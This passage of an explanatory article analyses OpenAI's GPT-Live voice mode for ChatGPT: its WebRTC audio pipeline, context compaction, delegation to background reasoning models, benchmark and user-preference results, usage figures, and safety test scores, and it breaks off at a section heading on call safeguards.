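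The company rewrote the software on the audio path in the programming language Go, replacing a Python version. Uberti and Malkani report that the new system's 95th percentile for frame delivery matched the old system's median, so 95% of frames now do at least as well as a typical frame did before. They don't give the times in milliseconds, so it is hard to tell how much of this improvement a user would notice.

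The audio travels over WebRTC, a standard for live sound and video on the internet. When data arrives late, WebRTC can stretch the sound slightly to cover the gap and then play the next part a little faster to catch up. It can also keep a call going when some data is lost or the user's connection changes.

### Moving a call without interrupting it

Each call runs on a copy of the model, called an instance, that holds the conversation so far in memory. OpenAI starts and stops instances as demand changes, so it sometimes has to move a call from one to another.

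To move a call to a new instance, OpenAI loads the conversation into the new instance while the first continues the call. The two run in parallel until the new one is fully ready, and then the system switches over. The user should hear the same voice continue without a break.

OpenAI uses the same method when a conversation grows too long. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window, and continuous audio steadily fills it. The system can shorten the older part of the conversation, a step called compaction, but this takes time. It also makes the model's cache useless, because the cached calculations are based on the original version, so the model has to process the shortened conversation from the beginning.

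Doing all this during a call would cause a pause, so OpenAI gives the shortened conversation to a replacement instance and lets the original keep talking until the replacement has caught up.

OpenAI tells developers that GPT-Live's default context window holds 128,000 tokens. When a conversation has used more than 90% of that, or 115,200 tokens, the system starts a replacement instance. The new instance receives the original instructions and up to 8,192 tokens of history, consisting of recent messages and, when available, a summary of older ones. ChatGPT's settings may differ.

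Most of what was in the window therefore disappears from the model's immediate memory. OpenAI warns developers that the summary may leave out older details and advises them to store important facts in their own apps. If the history contains only text, which seems likely, the new instance also loses the sound of the earlier conversation, including any reluctance in the user's voice. On a long call, users may want to repeat important details from the start.

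Compaction does not remove every limit on a long call. Uberti and Malkani wrote in August that the system could compact a conversation whenever necessary, but in late November OpenAI's help article still listed the context limit as a reason a call might end. OpenAI has not explained the difference. Compaction may sometimes fail, or ChatGPT may limit how often it happens.

### Starting a call faster

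A call also has to start quickly after the user taps the Voice button. WebRTC combines several older protocols, each with its own opening exchange of messages. Some of these exchanges repeat the same work, such as checks that protect a server from floods of fake traffic. Starting an ordinary WebRTC session takes six network round trips, each a message to the server and a reply.

OpenAI developed a set of changes called the WebRTC Abridged Roundtrip Protocol, or WARP, which cuts the six round trips to one. It sends the messages that set up encryption together with those that test the connection, and settles some other details in advance. If each round trip took 50 milliseconds, this part of the start-up would fall from 300 milliseconds to 50.

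Before WebRTC can connect, the device and the server normally have to exchange technical details about the call. A second technique, Instant Connect, arranges these details ahead of time without reserving space on a server. The normal exchange runs alongside it, so the app loses no time if the earlier details are out of date. When both techniques work, the first packet from the user's device is enough to start the session.

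These changes shorten the wait before a conversation starts but have little effect on how quickly GPT-Live answers afterward. OpenAI designed WARP as an open specification and is taking it through the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. Two widely used WebRTC libraries already support it, so other companies' voice apps can benefit.

### The silent test on real calls

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the system on real ChatGPT Voice calls. It sent a small but growing share of calls to both Advanced and GPT-Live. Users heard only Advanced's replies, while GPT-Live processed the same calls in the background.

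OpenAI had estimated capacity partly from how much work its graphics processors (GPUs) could handle. The test showed that other parts of the system mattered just as much, because every open call keeps sending frames through ordinary processors, queues and network links. One supporting component reached its limit earlier than load tests had predicted, so requests piled up behind it and delays grew. OpenAI then began measuring capacity by the number of simultaneous calls it could support with every frame on time.

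A long distance to the data center could also delay a call at several points, both at the start and during the conversation. OpenAI moved the models closer to users and began to check delays separately by region.

Some faults appeared only in long calls or calls that did not end cleanly. Long sessions strained memory, and users who reconnected forced the system to restore a conversation. Even an ordinary hang-up could cause errors if parts of the system shut down in the wrong order. OpenAI also found that dashboard averages could hide a single faulty server, and that some live systems had different settings from the ones it had tested. It responded with more detailed monitoring, gradual rollouts and ways to turn off individual parts quickly.

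The method tested capacity and reliability well, but it was a poor test of conversation because users' pauses and interruptions were responses to Advanced rather than to GPT-Live. OpenAI needed separate tests with people talking to GPT-Live to find out whether its timing felt natural.

### Where turn-taking still fails

In July, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT Voice would wait when a user took a moment to think. In early results, Speak, a language-learning company and OpenAI customer, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. OpenAI published the figure in its own announcement.

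When a user pauses, GPT-Live still has to judge whether they want an answer. *One model talks, another one thinks* argues that a full-duplex model no longer has to guess whether a pause marks the end of a turn, but this seems too strong given Moshi's poor results with pauses. But GPT-Live can reconsider almost immediately, whereas a turn detector that mistakes a pause for the end of a turn sends the model an incomplete question.

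According to OpenAI's help article, users can ask Live at the start of a call to wait until they request a response. This may help someone who wants to think aloud, but a long pause or a sound in the room can still make Live respond.

In a group, Live may answer a remark that one person made to another. A phone's microphone usually combines all nearby voices into one audio stream, so the model has to work out who is speaking and whether they are speaking to ChatGPT. The words alone may not show this, since "What should we do tomorrow?" asked at a dinner table could be meant for ChatGPT or for another person.

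When the user and ChatGPT talk at the same time, Live should follow the latest part of the conversation, but it may miss some of the user's words. A weak network connection or the microphone's settings can make this worse.

OpenAI recommends headphones or a quieter room. Headphones probably help in part because they keep ChatGPT's voice from reaching the microphone. Kyutai trained Moshi to handle this echo by adding delayed copies of Moshi's voice to the user's side of the training recordings. iPhone users can also turn on Voice Isolation in Control Center during a call. To speak to someone else, users can mute the microphone without ending the conversation.

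## How GPT-Live hands harder questions to another model

Suppose the user with the job offer now asks how much it costs to rent a one-bedroom flat in Leeds, and whether the new salary would cover it. The answer depends on current rents, but GPT-Live-1's knowledge stops at July 31, 2025, according to OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-Live 1*. So GPT-Live has to pass the question to a background model that can search the web.

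The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* calls this split between conversation and reasoning the biggest change in GPT-Live, because earlier live voice models were "barely usable for serious work".

### One question from start to finish

At the start of a call, before the user has asked anything, ChatGPT's server opens a session with the background model and has it process the conversation so far, a step that Uberti and Malkani call prefilling. The server also sets up the tools the model will need, so the model can start on the first delegated question right away.

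When the rent question comes, the voice model has to decide whether to request help from another model. In the API, it does this by generating a special marker, according to OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*. It may also say something like "I'm checking that", but OpenAI warns developers that the phrase does not confirm that any work has started. ChatGPT probably uses the same kind of marker, although OpenAI has documented it only for developers.

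The background model receives the context of the conversation, looks up rents and compares them with the salary. Meanwhile, GPT-Live keeps talking and listening. If the user adds that the flat has to allow a dog, that changes the task, so under OpenAI's template for developers the voice model should delegate again. Under the same template, it should not guess the result while it waits.

Once the answer is ready, GPT-Live explains it aloud. Speech and background work run independently, so the background model can finish a task without the user hearing the result, for example if the user interrupts the answer.

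Interrupting GPT-Live doesn't stop the background work. OpenAI tells developers to treat "Stop talking" as a request for silence and "Cancel my booking" as a task for the background model. In the API, the developer's app controls whether the work continues or is cancelled. OpenAI hasn't explained how ChatGPT handles this, so users who want to cancel a task should probably name it instead of just saying "stop".

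### How OpenAI shortens the wait

GPT-Live can fill a short wait with conversation, but Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that it cannot hide an arbitrarily long one. OpenAI therefore tried to save time at every stage of a delegated request, from sending it to the right server to running the tools.

Besides loading the background model early, OpenAI keeps its session open for the whole call and sends each new request to the same place. The system can then reuse calculations from earlier in the conversation, a technique called prompt caching.

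OpenAI also adjusted how hard the background model reasons, how much it can write and how many rounds of tool calls it can make. Some of these changes could make answers faster but less thorough. Uberti and Malkani don't give the settings OpenAI chose or say how much time they saved.

GPT-Live can keep talking while it waits for background work because the audio has its own path. InfoQ (2026) describes the link to that work as asynchronous, so during a 20-second search, for example, GPT-Live can talk with the user about their commute.

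The rent figures still arrive 20 seconds after the request, by which time the user may have moved on or changed the question. OpenAI gives developers the example of a user who switches a request from Friday to Thursday while the first search is still running. The app has to recognize that the Friday result is out of date and ignore it.

OpenAI announced on October 7 that GPT-6 can begin answering in text chats while it is still thinking or using tools, then add more findings. This could help with slow answers in GPT-Live, but OpenAI didn't say whether GPT-Live can use partial answers.

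### Turning overlapping speech into messages

The chat window shows separate messages from the user and ChatGPT, and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems also require a conversation split into turns. GPT-Live works with continuous sound, so a server has to divide the conversation into messages during the call.

The server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who has the floor, and builds a queue of messages. The newest message is provisional, so its text, timing and speaker can change as more speech arrives. Once one person has held the floor long enough, the server finalizes the message.

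Overlapping speech makes this harder. If ChatGPT says "mm hmm" while the user describes the job, that usually shouldn't become a separate message, but a question it interrupts to ask about the one-year contract often should. When the user speaks during ChatGPT's answer, the server tries to keep the displayed answer coherent, so the chat window may not show exactly where the user spoke.

Finalizing messages too early produces a fragmented history, sometimes in an unstable order. Waiting too long delays the transcript and every feature that depends on it. OpenAI therefore keeps two versions of the conversation:

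- The speculative version shows the current best guess. The chat window uses it because the app can correct text that is already on the screen.
- The authoritative version is the final record of what each speaker said. OpenAI's analytics use this one.

Uberti and Malkani don't specify which version the safety systems use. A check that acts mid-sentence has to run before the final record is ready, so at least some checks probably use provisional text or the audio itself.

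Outside developers have to group the speech into messages themselves. The API sends them transcript fragments with approximate times, such as "What is" from 1,000 to 1,200 milliseconds. OpenAI suggests adding each speaker's fragments to a separate caption, so that "I'd like" and "to change my booking" can share one speech bubble even if the assistant says "Sure" in between.

In September, OpenAI said that GPT-Live-1 also supports turn detection for apps that need explicit boundaries. The transcript fragments have no marker for the end of a turn.

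### Newer models, plugins and tasks

At launch, the background model depended on the reasoning level the user chose. OpenAI used GPT-5.5 Instant for the Instant level and GPT-5.5 Thinking for Medium and High. The smaller voice model, GPT-Live-1 mini, could delegate only to GPT-5.5 Instant.

On September 9, OpenAI added GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, with the choice depending on the user's plan. Two weeks later, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* that Voice could use all three GPT-6 models: Astra, the most capable, and the smaller Sol and Luna.

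Hall's report may not have applied to ordinary voice chats at the time. OpenAI's release note for that day doesn't mention the models, and the previous day's note announced Sol and Luna only for ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Text chats began getting Sol on October 7 and Luna a day later. Live uses the same model controls as text chats, so it probably got each model at the same time, but OpenAI's notes don't confirm this.

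| Date in 2026 | Background models | New uses of Live |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking | Web search and harder questions |
| July 23 | No change announced | Starting tasks and checking on agents in the desktop app |
| September 9 | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | No new uses announced |
| September 23 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna as well, according to Hall | Plugins, and ChatGPT Work on the web and phones |
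| October 15 | No change announced | More ways of telling the user that a search is under way |

Thurrott pointed out that plugins were missing at launch, and Hall called their absence "a big disconnect" for voice users. The user with the job offer can now ask whether the start date in Leeds clashes with anything in their calendar.

ChatGPT Work extends delegation to longer jobs. The user could ask for a spreadsheet that compares the cost of living in the two cities, then keep talking or end the call while ChatGPT works on it. Delays matter less here because users don't expect a spreadsheet as quickly as a spoken reply.

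Other companies have also divided the work between conversation and reasoning. *One model talks, another one thinks* cites TML-Interaction-Small, a system from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that pairs a conversational model with a background reasoner. Alibaba trained the "thinker" and "talker" in Qwen2.5-Omni as one system, whereas OpenAI runs its two models separately.

### What developers can configure

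Developers who use GPT-Live in their own apps choose between two forms of delegation. OpenAI recommends starting with Responses delegation, named after its standard interface for text models. With this form, OpenAI runs the background model and passes context and results between it and GPT-Live.

With client delegation, the developer's app does this work and can use any model, including one from another company. GPT-Live sends a signal that requests help but doesn't contain the user's question, so the app has to work out the request from the transcript and its own records. This takes more effort, but the developer can check an answer, or remove private details from it, before GPT-Live receives it.

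The developer has to choose the voice, the voice model and the form of delegation before the call starts. With Responses delegation, the following settings can change during the call:

- **Background model:** OpenAI suggests starting with GPT-6 Luna and trying GPT-6 Sol for more complex tasks.
- **Reasoning effort:** More effort can improve an answer but takes longer.
- **Tools:** The choices include web search, file search, running code and generating images.
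- **Service tier:** Some models offer a faster tier for calls in which delay matters.
- **Instructions:** The background model has its own prompt, where OpenAI recommends putting business rules and detailed procedures.

An app can also start work before GPT-Live delegates anything. It might check which appointments are free while the caller is still describing what they want. The caller may change their mind, so the app has to be ready to discard the result.

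OpenAI's September announcement includes favorable customer reports. Alex Levy, Yelp's chief technology officer, described "meaningful improvements" in how Yelp's phone service handles calls, such as those for reservations and food orders, but gave no figures. Tony Stoyanov, the technology chief of a company that handles patient calls, said GPT-Live-1 had replaced a cascaded system and removed 23,000 lines of code.

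### When GPT-Live answers alone

In its template, OpenAI instructs the voice model to delegate requests that need a tool or careful reasoning. The voice model should answer by itself when the answer is already in the conversation or in an earlier result that is still current. It should also ask any brief clarifying question itself.

The user's question about rent clearly needs a search, while "Which job did I say paid more?" clearly needs only the earlier conversation. "Should I take the job?" is harder to classify. The voice model itself decides whether to offer a quick opinion or treat the question as one that needs more thought.

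The background model a user selects, even GPT-6 Astra, therefore probably affects only the questions GPT-Live delegates. OpenAI's July results for knowledge and reasoning all came from GPT-Live paired with a background model, so they don't show how well the voice model answers alone. OpenAI also used delegation in the evaluations in its system card, the safety report for the launch.

Asking ChatGPT to search or to think a question through should make it more likely to delegate, because both requests match the conditions in OpenAI's template. OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT's own instructions, which may differ from the template.

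On September 14, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from Instant to a reasoning model when a question seemed to need it. The release note covers ChatGPT generally and doesn't mention Voice. If the same rule applies to Live, a user who leaves the reasoning level on Instant will get a quick background answer even to a difficult question.

### How much of the background answer the user hears

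OpenAI tells developers that it trained GPT-Live to paraphrase the results an app sends it to say aloud. An app that needs exact wording has to play its own audio clip.

An app can send several updates, each containing up to 500 tokens, or roughly 375 English words. At 150 words a minute, a single update of that length would take two and a half minutes to say, so the limit leaves room for a long answer.

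OpenAI's advice to developers is more likely to keep answers short. OpenAI recommends sending GPT-Live only the relevant facts, the task's status and the next step. In its sample code for connecting GPT-Live to Codex, the app requests a reply in "two short spoken sentences".

OpenAI has not documented how long the background model's answers are in ChatGPT, or how much of them GPT-Live passes on. The same voice model probably paraphrases them in ChatGPT too, and the user probably hears a condensed version. If the background model wrote the six paragraphs on salary, rent and family that Standard would have read in full, GPT-Live might mention only the main points.

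The text on the screen may not include the detail left out of the spoken reply. OpenAI says Live's replies appear in the chat as ChatGPT speaks them, but doesn't say whether a longer background answer appears too. A user who wants the full version can ask GPT-Live for more detail, but ending the call and typing the question into the same chat is probably more reliable, because the text model then answers directly.

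Photos seem to involve a similar step. GPT-Live-1 cannot process images, so OpenAI tells developers to send them to a background model that can, and to give the voice model the findings as text. ChatGPT probably does the same when a user attaches a picture in Live, so the voice model would work from a description of the flat, not the photo itself.

Delegation may also bring back one of Standard's weaknesses. In its suggested instructions for background models, OpenAI warns that they will be working from transcripts, which can contain mistakes and unfinished phrases. If ChatGPT's background model also receives only text, it misses the reluctance in the user's voice about Leeds and may assess the move without taking it into account. GPT-Live can still deliver the answer gently.

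## Whether GPT-Live outperforms the modes it replaces

GPT-Live is very likely better than Advanced at both conversation and hard questions. It is unclear whether GPT-Live is better than Standard, because OpenAI has not published a test comparing the two, and no outside group appears to have compared the quality of their answers.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's July launch and covers GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini. Since October, OpenAI has been replacing both with the 1.1 versions, but its release note includes no test scores. The July results are therefore still the best guide to what people will get on December 11.

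### How people rated the conversations

OpenAI designed new tests of how pleasant a conversation feels and how well it flows. Human raters compared GPT-Live with Advanced in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. They judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and how natural the exchange felt, and said which system they preferred overall.

The results come from OpenAI's charts, which Indriawan (2026) reproduced in *GPT-Live review* on the website of a company that sells AI customer service software. A preference rate of 50% would mean a tie with Advanced.

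| Model | Preferred to Advanced | Flow, average out of 7 | Pleasantness, average out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 75.7% | 4.96 | 5.19 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 69.2% | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Advanced | – | 3.80 | 3.82 |

GPT-Live-1 won about three out of four comparisons. The ratings, unlike the preference rates, show how large the difference felt. The mini model led Advanced by about half a point for flow and two-thirds of a point for pleasantness, less than half the full model's lead. Raters still preferred the mini model more than two-thirds of the time, so many probably chose it by a small margin.

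This matters most to people on the Free and Go plans. They now get the successor to the mini model, so 69.2% is the more relevant figure for them.

Although GPT-Live clearly won on average, many people would choose differently. Raters did not favor GPT-Live-1 in about a quarter of the comparisons, or the mini model in almost a third. Some of those results may reflect one bad conversation rather than a lasting preference for Advanced. But removing the older mode moves everyone to GPT-Live, including people who would prefer Advanced.

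OpenAI did not say in its launch post how many raters took part, how it chose them or which languages they spoke. Language could matter, because OpenAI warned in the same post that GPT-Live might have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in some languages. Hiding which system was which would also have been hard, since only GPT-Live murmurs "mhmm" while the other person is talking. Raters who knew they were hearing the new model may have rated it more generously.

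The criteria also suit GPT-Live, because OpenAI built the model to improve turn-taking and flow and then asked people mainly about those qualities. That is a reasonable test of the design, but a user who cares most about detailed answers might rank the modes differently. Ten minutes is also too short to reveal problems that appear in long calls or habits that become irritating after a month.

### Science questions and web searches

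OpenAI also tested the modes on the science test GPQA and the web search test BrowseComp. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. On BrowseComp, a system usually has to search many times and combine what it finds.

Indriawan lists the scores for each reasoning level:

| System | Background model | GPQA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | None | 45.3% | 0.7% |
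| GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-5.5 Instant | 74.9% | 31.6% |
| GPT-Live-1, Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | 76.5% | 35.1% |
| GPT-Live-1, Medium | GPT-5.5 Thinking, medium effort | 81.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-Live-1, High | GPT-5.5 Thinking, high effort | 84.2% | 75.2% |

The background model probably accounts for most of the improvement. The last three rows use the same voice model, but the BrowseComp score rises by 40.1 percentage points from Instant to High, entirely because GPT-Live uses a stronger background model. That rise is more than half of the total gain over Advanced.

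GPT-Live-1 mini and GPT-Live-1 at the Instant level use different voice models but consult the same background model. Their scores differ by only 1.6 points on GPQA and 3.5 on BrowseComp, so the choice of voice model made little difference to the results.

The first jump, from Advanced to the Instant level, is harder to break down by cause because OpenAI changed the voice model and added a background model at the same time. A score for GPT-Live-1 without delegation would separate the two effects. OpenAI has not released one, though its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that both voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence tests.

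Indriawan describes GPT-Live as a new interface rather than "a new brain". The distinction may not matter much to users, because they get the better answer either way unless GPT-Live answers alone.

The settings that score highest also take the longest to answer. Benchmark scores don't reflect this delay, but someone on a call has to wait through it. Indriawan warns that answers to complex questions can lag, especially at the High level. Free users could not choose that level in July, so they got the system that scored 31.6% on BrowseComp rather than the one that scored 75.2%.

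### Simulated support calls

OpenAI's third comparison was τ³-Voice Telecom, which simulates calls to a phone company. One model plays a customer with a problem, such as a phone that has lost its data connection, and the voice system has to solve it over several exchanges. The test is closer to ordinary use than an exam is, because the system has to ask questions, remember the replies and act on them.

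GPT-Live-1 outperformed Advanced here too. But OpenAI used an internal variant of the test, in which its latest reasoning models simulated the customer. A customer who explains the problem clearly makes the task easier, so these scores can't be compared with other companies' results on the standard test.

A related public test, τ-Voice, gives some idea of how hard such calls are. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* describes the test, which was made by the testing company Artificial Analysis and has 278 scenarios involving airlines, shops and phone companies. It adds accents, background noise and lost data. Before GPT-Live, the best system, from Elon Musk's company xAI, completed 52.1% of the tasks. GPT-Realtime-2, then OpenAI's main voice model for developers, completed 39.8%.

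OpenAI reported newer results in September, when it released GPT-Live-1 to developers. It ranked GPT-Live-1 first on Tau3, a set of spoken customer service tasks, with GPT-6 Astra working in the background. The ranking reflects the combined performance of both models, and Astra was much newer than the GPT-5.5 models OpenAI had used in July.

A second result from September is more informative about the voice model itself, because Full Duplex Bench tests how a system handles pauses, interruptions and short acknowledgments, which depend far less on the background model. GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an updated version of OpenAI's earlier voice model for developers. Advanced was not tested, but it relies on an older generation of models, so GPT-Live-1 would probably have beaten it too.

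### The missing comparison with Standard

Standard appears in OpenAI's launch post only in a sample conversation chosen to illustrate slow replies and long pauses. The system card compares GPT-Live only with the models behind Advanced. Agora's engineers tested Standard's speed and its reaction to noise, but not the content of its answers.

GPT-Live could outperform Advanced without outperforming Standard, because some users already preferred Standard to Advanced. One user quoted by TechRadar in 2025 called Standard "far superior" in the relevance of its answers. *Concern*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes Standard's answers as trustworthy and Advanced's as shallow.

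The benchmark results are an especially poor guide to how GPT-Live compares with Standard. In July, Standard and GPT-Live's Instant level both used GPT-5.5 Instant, so they might score about the same on a GPQA question read aloud, provided Standard transcribed it correctly. Advanced had no such model, which is why the gap between it and GPT-Live was so large.

The two benchmarks also don't measure depth. A GPQA answer is one of four options and a BrowseComp answer is a short fact, so a system can score well while explaining very little. People who like Standard often want the full written answer read to them. To compare the modes on depth, testers would have to give Standard and Live the same questions, with the same text model behind both, and ask people which spoken answer was more useful.

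GPT-Live would almost certainly respond faster and handle turn-taking better than Standard, but Standard might give more complete answers. Any estimate of how many people would prefer each overall would be a guess.

### What early reviewers found

Reviewers who tried GPT-Live in July generally agreed with OpenAI's raters about the quality of its conversation. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, had early access for a few weeks and called the new model "very impressive". He had mostly given up on ChatGPT's voice mode because the old model was too weak to help him think through ideas. His longest conversation with GPT-Live lasted an hour.

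GPT-Live also kept interrupting Willison to laugh at remarks that were not jokes, which he found rude and condescending. A turn-based system could not have had this problem. He thinks a question about where owls hide before dusk set it off. He reported the problem to OpenAI, which seems to have made it less common.

His experience shows that a model's ability to murmur or laugh at any moment can both help and annoy, because it creates many more chances to do so at the wrong time. 钛媒体's *OpenAI的新语音模型，先把用户烦到了* ("OpenAI's new voice model began by annoying users"), a Chinese article published the day after the launch, focused on this problem. The line below its headline adds that a voice assistant also has to learn to shut up.

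TechRadar's *Got ChatGPT's new voice mode?* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged several early bugs, and it told readers how to switch back to the older modes. Some of the problems may have been temporary, but OpenAI's help article still warned in late October that Live could interrupt.

Indriawan found that GPT-Live worked well when a speaker trailed off or changed course, and recommended it to people who already talk to ChatGPT. According to the review, the most common complaint was the lack of video and screen sharing, but GPT-Live also sometimes gave wrong answers confidently. A more natural voice could plausibly make such answers more convincing, though the review doesn't measure how often that happens. Indriawan's employer sells a competing approach to customer support, so the review's advice to support teams deserves more caution than its description of the app.

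The same review cites the website Digg's count of 482 launch-day reactions, 78% of them positive. The similarity to OpenAI's 75.7% is probably a coincidence, because the Digg figure covers people who chose to post about a new product, some of whom may have seen only the demonstration.

These reviews all date from the first week, before the bug fixes, plugins, newer background models and GPT-Live-1.1, so many of their details are out of date. Several people outside OpenAI felt the conversation was better, but none of the reviewers ran a controlled comparison with Standard.

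### What the usage figures can show

OpenAI's November announcement cited popularity rather than test scores. McNeal reports that the company claimed voice use had nearly doubled since GPT-Live's release and that nearly everyone who uses Voice now uses GPT-Live.

Sunny K S points out that OpenAI did not define "usage". It could mean people, calls or minutes, which can grow at different rates. If ten people each talked to ChatGPT for 10 minutes a week in June and now talk for 19, total minutes have nearly doubled but the number of users hasn't changed.

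OpenAI has released two weekly user counts, but both include Dictation, which doesn't use GPT-Live to hold a conversation. The July count was more than 150 million. By early November it was 250 million, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of the newsletter Big Technology's interview with Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product.

That is an increase of at most 67%, well short of "nearly doubled", so OpenAI probably used a different measure in the announcement, such as minutes or the number of people who use Voice without Dictation.

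ChatGPT as a whole was also growing. Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that it was about to reach 1 billion weekly users in late July. Fry put the number at 1.2 billion on November 2, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The share of users who spoke to ChatGPT therefore rose from roughly 15% to 21%. If the share had stayed at its July level, about 180 million users would have spoken to ChatGPT in November, not 250 million.

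So speech use grew faster than ChatGPT did, and GPT-Live is a likely reason, though not the only possible one. Since July, OpenAI has also brought Voice back to the Mac, connected it to plugins and added it to ChatGPT Work. Some of the growth could have come from Dictation, but the published totals don't show how much.

The claim that nearly everyone uses GPT-Live is weaker evidence of quality. OpenAI made it the default on July 8, so tapping the Voice button starts Live unless the user has changed the voice settings, which many users have probably never opened. Someone who uses Live in the car and Standard at home might also count as a GPT-Live user, depending on how OpenAI counted.

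The figure is some evidence that most people didn't find Live unbearable, since switching back took only a few taps. A better measure would be the share of regular Standard and Advanced users who tried Live for a few weeks and then went back. OpenAI may well have this number, but it hasn't published it.

"Nearly everyone" can also leave out many people. The figures in the table below are hypothetical because OpenAI has not disclosed how many people use Voice without Dictation or what percentage still use the older modes.

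| Assumed weekly Voice users | If 1% use an older mode | If 0.1% use an older mode |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 500,000 people | 50,000 people |
| 100 million | 1 million people | 100,000 people |
| 200 million | 2 million people | 200,000 people |

TechRadar may be right that the angry users are a small group, but a small share of ChatGPT users can still be a lot of people. With 100 million Voice users, for example, a million would still be using Standard or Advanced every week after 99% had moved to GPT-Live. OpenAI's averages are also least informative about the angry users, because most of them have been able to try Live since July and have kept an older mode.

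## Safety tests, safeguards and emotional reliance

From December 11, almost everyone who talks to ChatGPT will depend on GPT-Live's safety training and on the software that monitors its calls. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Live gave far fewer unsafe answers about self-harm and illegal activity than Advanced did. Results were mixed for emotional reliance, the risk that a more humanlike voice seems most likely to increase.

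### How OpenAI tested GPT-Live against Advanced

OpenAI describes two sets of tests in its July system card. For the first, it used recordings of real conversations from people who had agreed to share their audio. It filtered out ineligible recordings, took steps to remove personal information and transcribed the audio. It then generated a response from each model and judged whether it was safe.

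OpenAI generated the audio for the second set by converting text prompts to speech. It based the prompts on its own safety policies and aimed them at difficult cases and at situations too rare to find easily in real conversations.

In its launch post, OpenAI listed self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, violence and sexual content among the areas it tested. The system card has no separate scores for psychosis and mania or for violence. Its categories "mental health" and "gore" are probably the closest.

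Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score for Advanced first, then GPT-Live. "Mini" marks the comparison between the smaller models behind each mode.

| Area | Real audio, full model | Real audio, mini | Generated audio, full model | Generated audio, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
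| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

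The system card doesn't define the scores. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* describes similar tests of text models, in which another AI model checks whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policies. A score of 0.96 therefore probably means that 96% of the answers passed.

These scores are more useful for comparing the models than for estimating how often ChatGPT gives unsafe answers in everyday use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts. On the real recordings about self-harm, for example, the failure rate fell from 11% with Advanced to 4% with GPT-Live-1.

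### The two exceptions

OpenAI said in July that GPT-Live performed comparably to or better than Advanced in "nearly all" areas. The two exceptions were in the tests with real audio, where GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88, and GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.95 on sexual content, down from 0.97.

According to OpenAI, neither drop is statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. The system card doesn't give the number of prompts. A gap of six points would normally become significant at about 270 prompts per model, so the emotional reliance test was probably smaller than that. With 100 prompts per model, Advanced would have failed 12 and GPT-Live-1 would have failed 18.

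GPT-Live-1's lower score on emotional reliance is more notable because the choice of real recordings favored the new models. OpenAI built each category around cases that Advanced had not yet handled well. A new model will usually beat an old one on examples picked for the old one's mistakes, even if it makes just as many mistakes elsewhere. The mini model had the same advantage and only matched its predecessor.

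Both GPT-Live models did much better than Advanced on emotional reliance in tests with generated audio. OpenAI says results on generated and real audio differ because real conversations often have a longer history and more ambiguous context, and because some users keep trying to steer the model toward unsafe answers. It acknowledges that good results on generated prompts may not carry over to real use. The real recordings are probably the better guide to emotional reliance, since it can develop gradually.

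Even the test with those recordings may not have covered tone of voice. It isn't clear from the system card whether GPT-Live heard the audio or received only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test could not show how the model responds to a shaking voice. OpenAI also doesn't mention grading the tone of GPT-Live's replies, although tone can make the same sentence sound neutral or intimate.

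All these results are for the July models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1. The July scores also don't show whether Live is safer than Standard, because OpenAI left Standard out of these tests.

### What the red teamers looked for

OpenAI also asked people inside and outside the company to try to provoke unsafe behavior from the model, a practice called red teaming. They tested the model in several languages, without the safeguards that monitor live calls. The first round took place before the model had any safety training, and two more followed as OpenAI improved it.

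The testers examined some risks that arise only with sound. They used childlike voices and distorted audio, and checked whether the model would identify a speaker or infer sensitive traits from someone's voice. They also tested for scams and manipulation.

Early rounds of testing showed that sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed the most work, while the model already followed OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI says later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust, but the system card gives no figures to support this. The lower score for emotional reliance suggests that OpenAI had not fully solved the problem by launch.

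A separate review covered the most severe risks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for deciding when a model needs extra protection. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither GPT-Live model, working without delegation, could plausibly reach the "High" level for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. When GPT-Live delegates a question to a background model, that model's safeguards apply. OpenAI promised to reassess the cybersecurity protections before giving GPT-Live more tools.

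### Safeguards during a call

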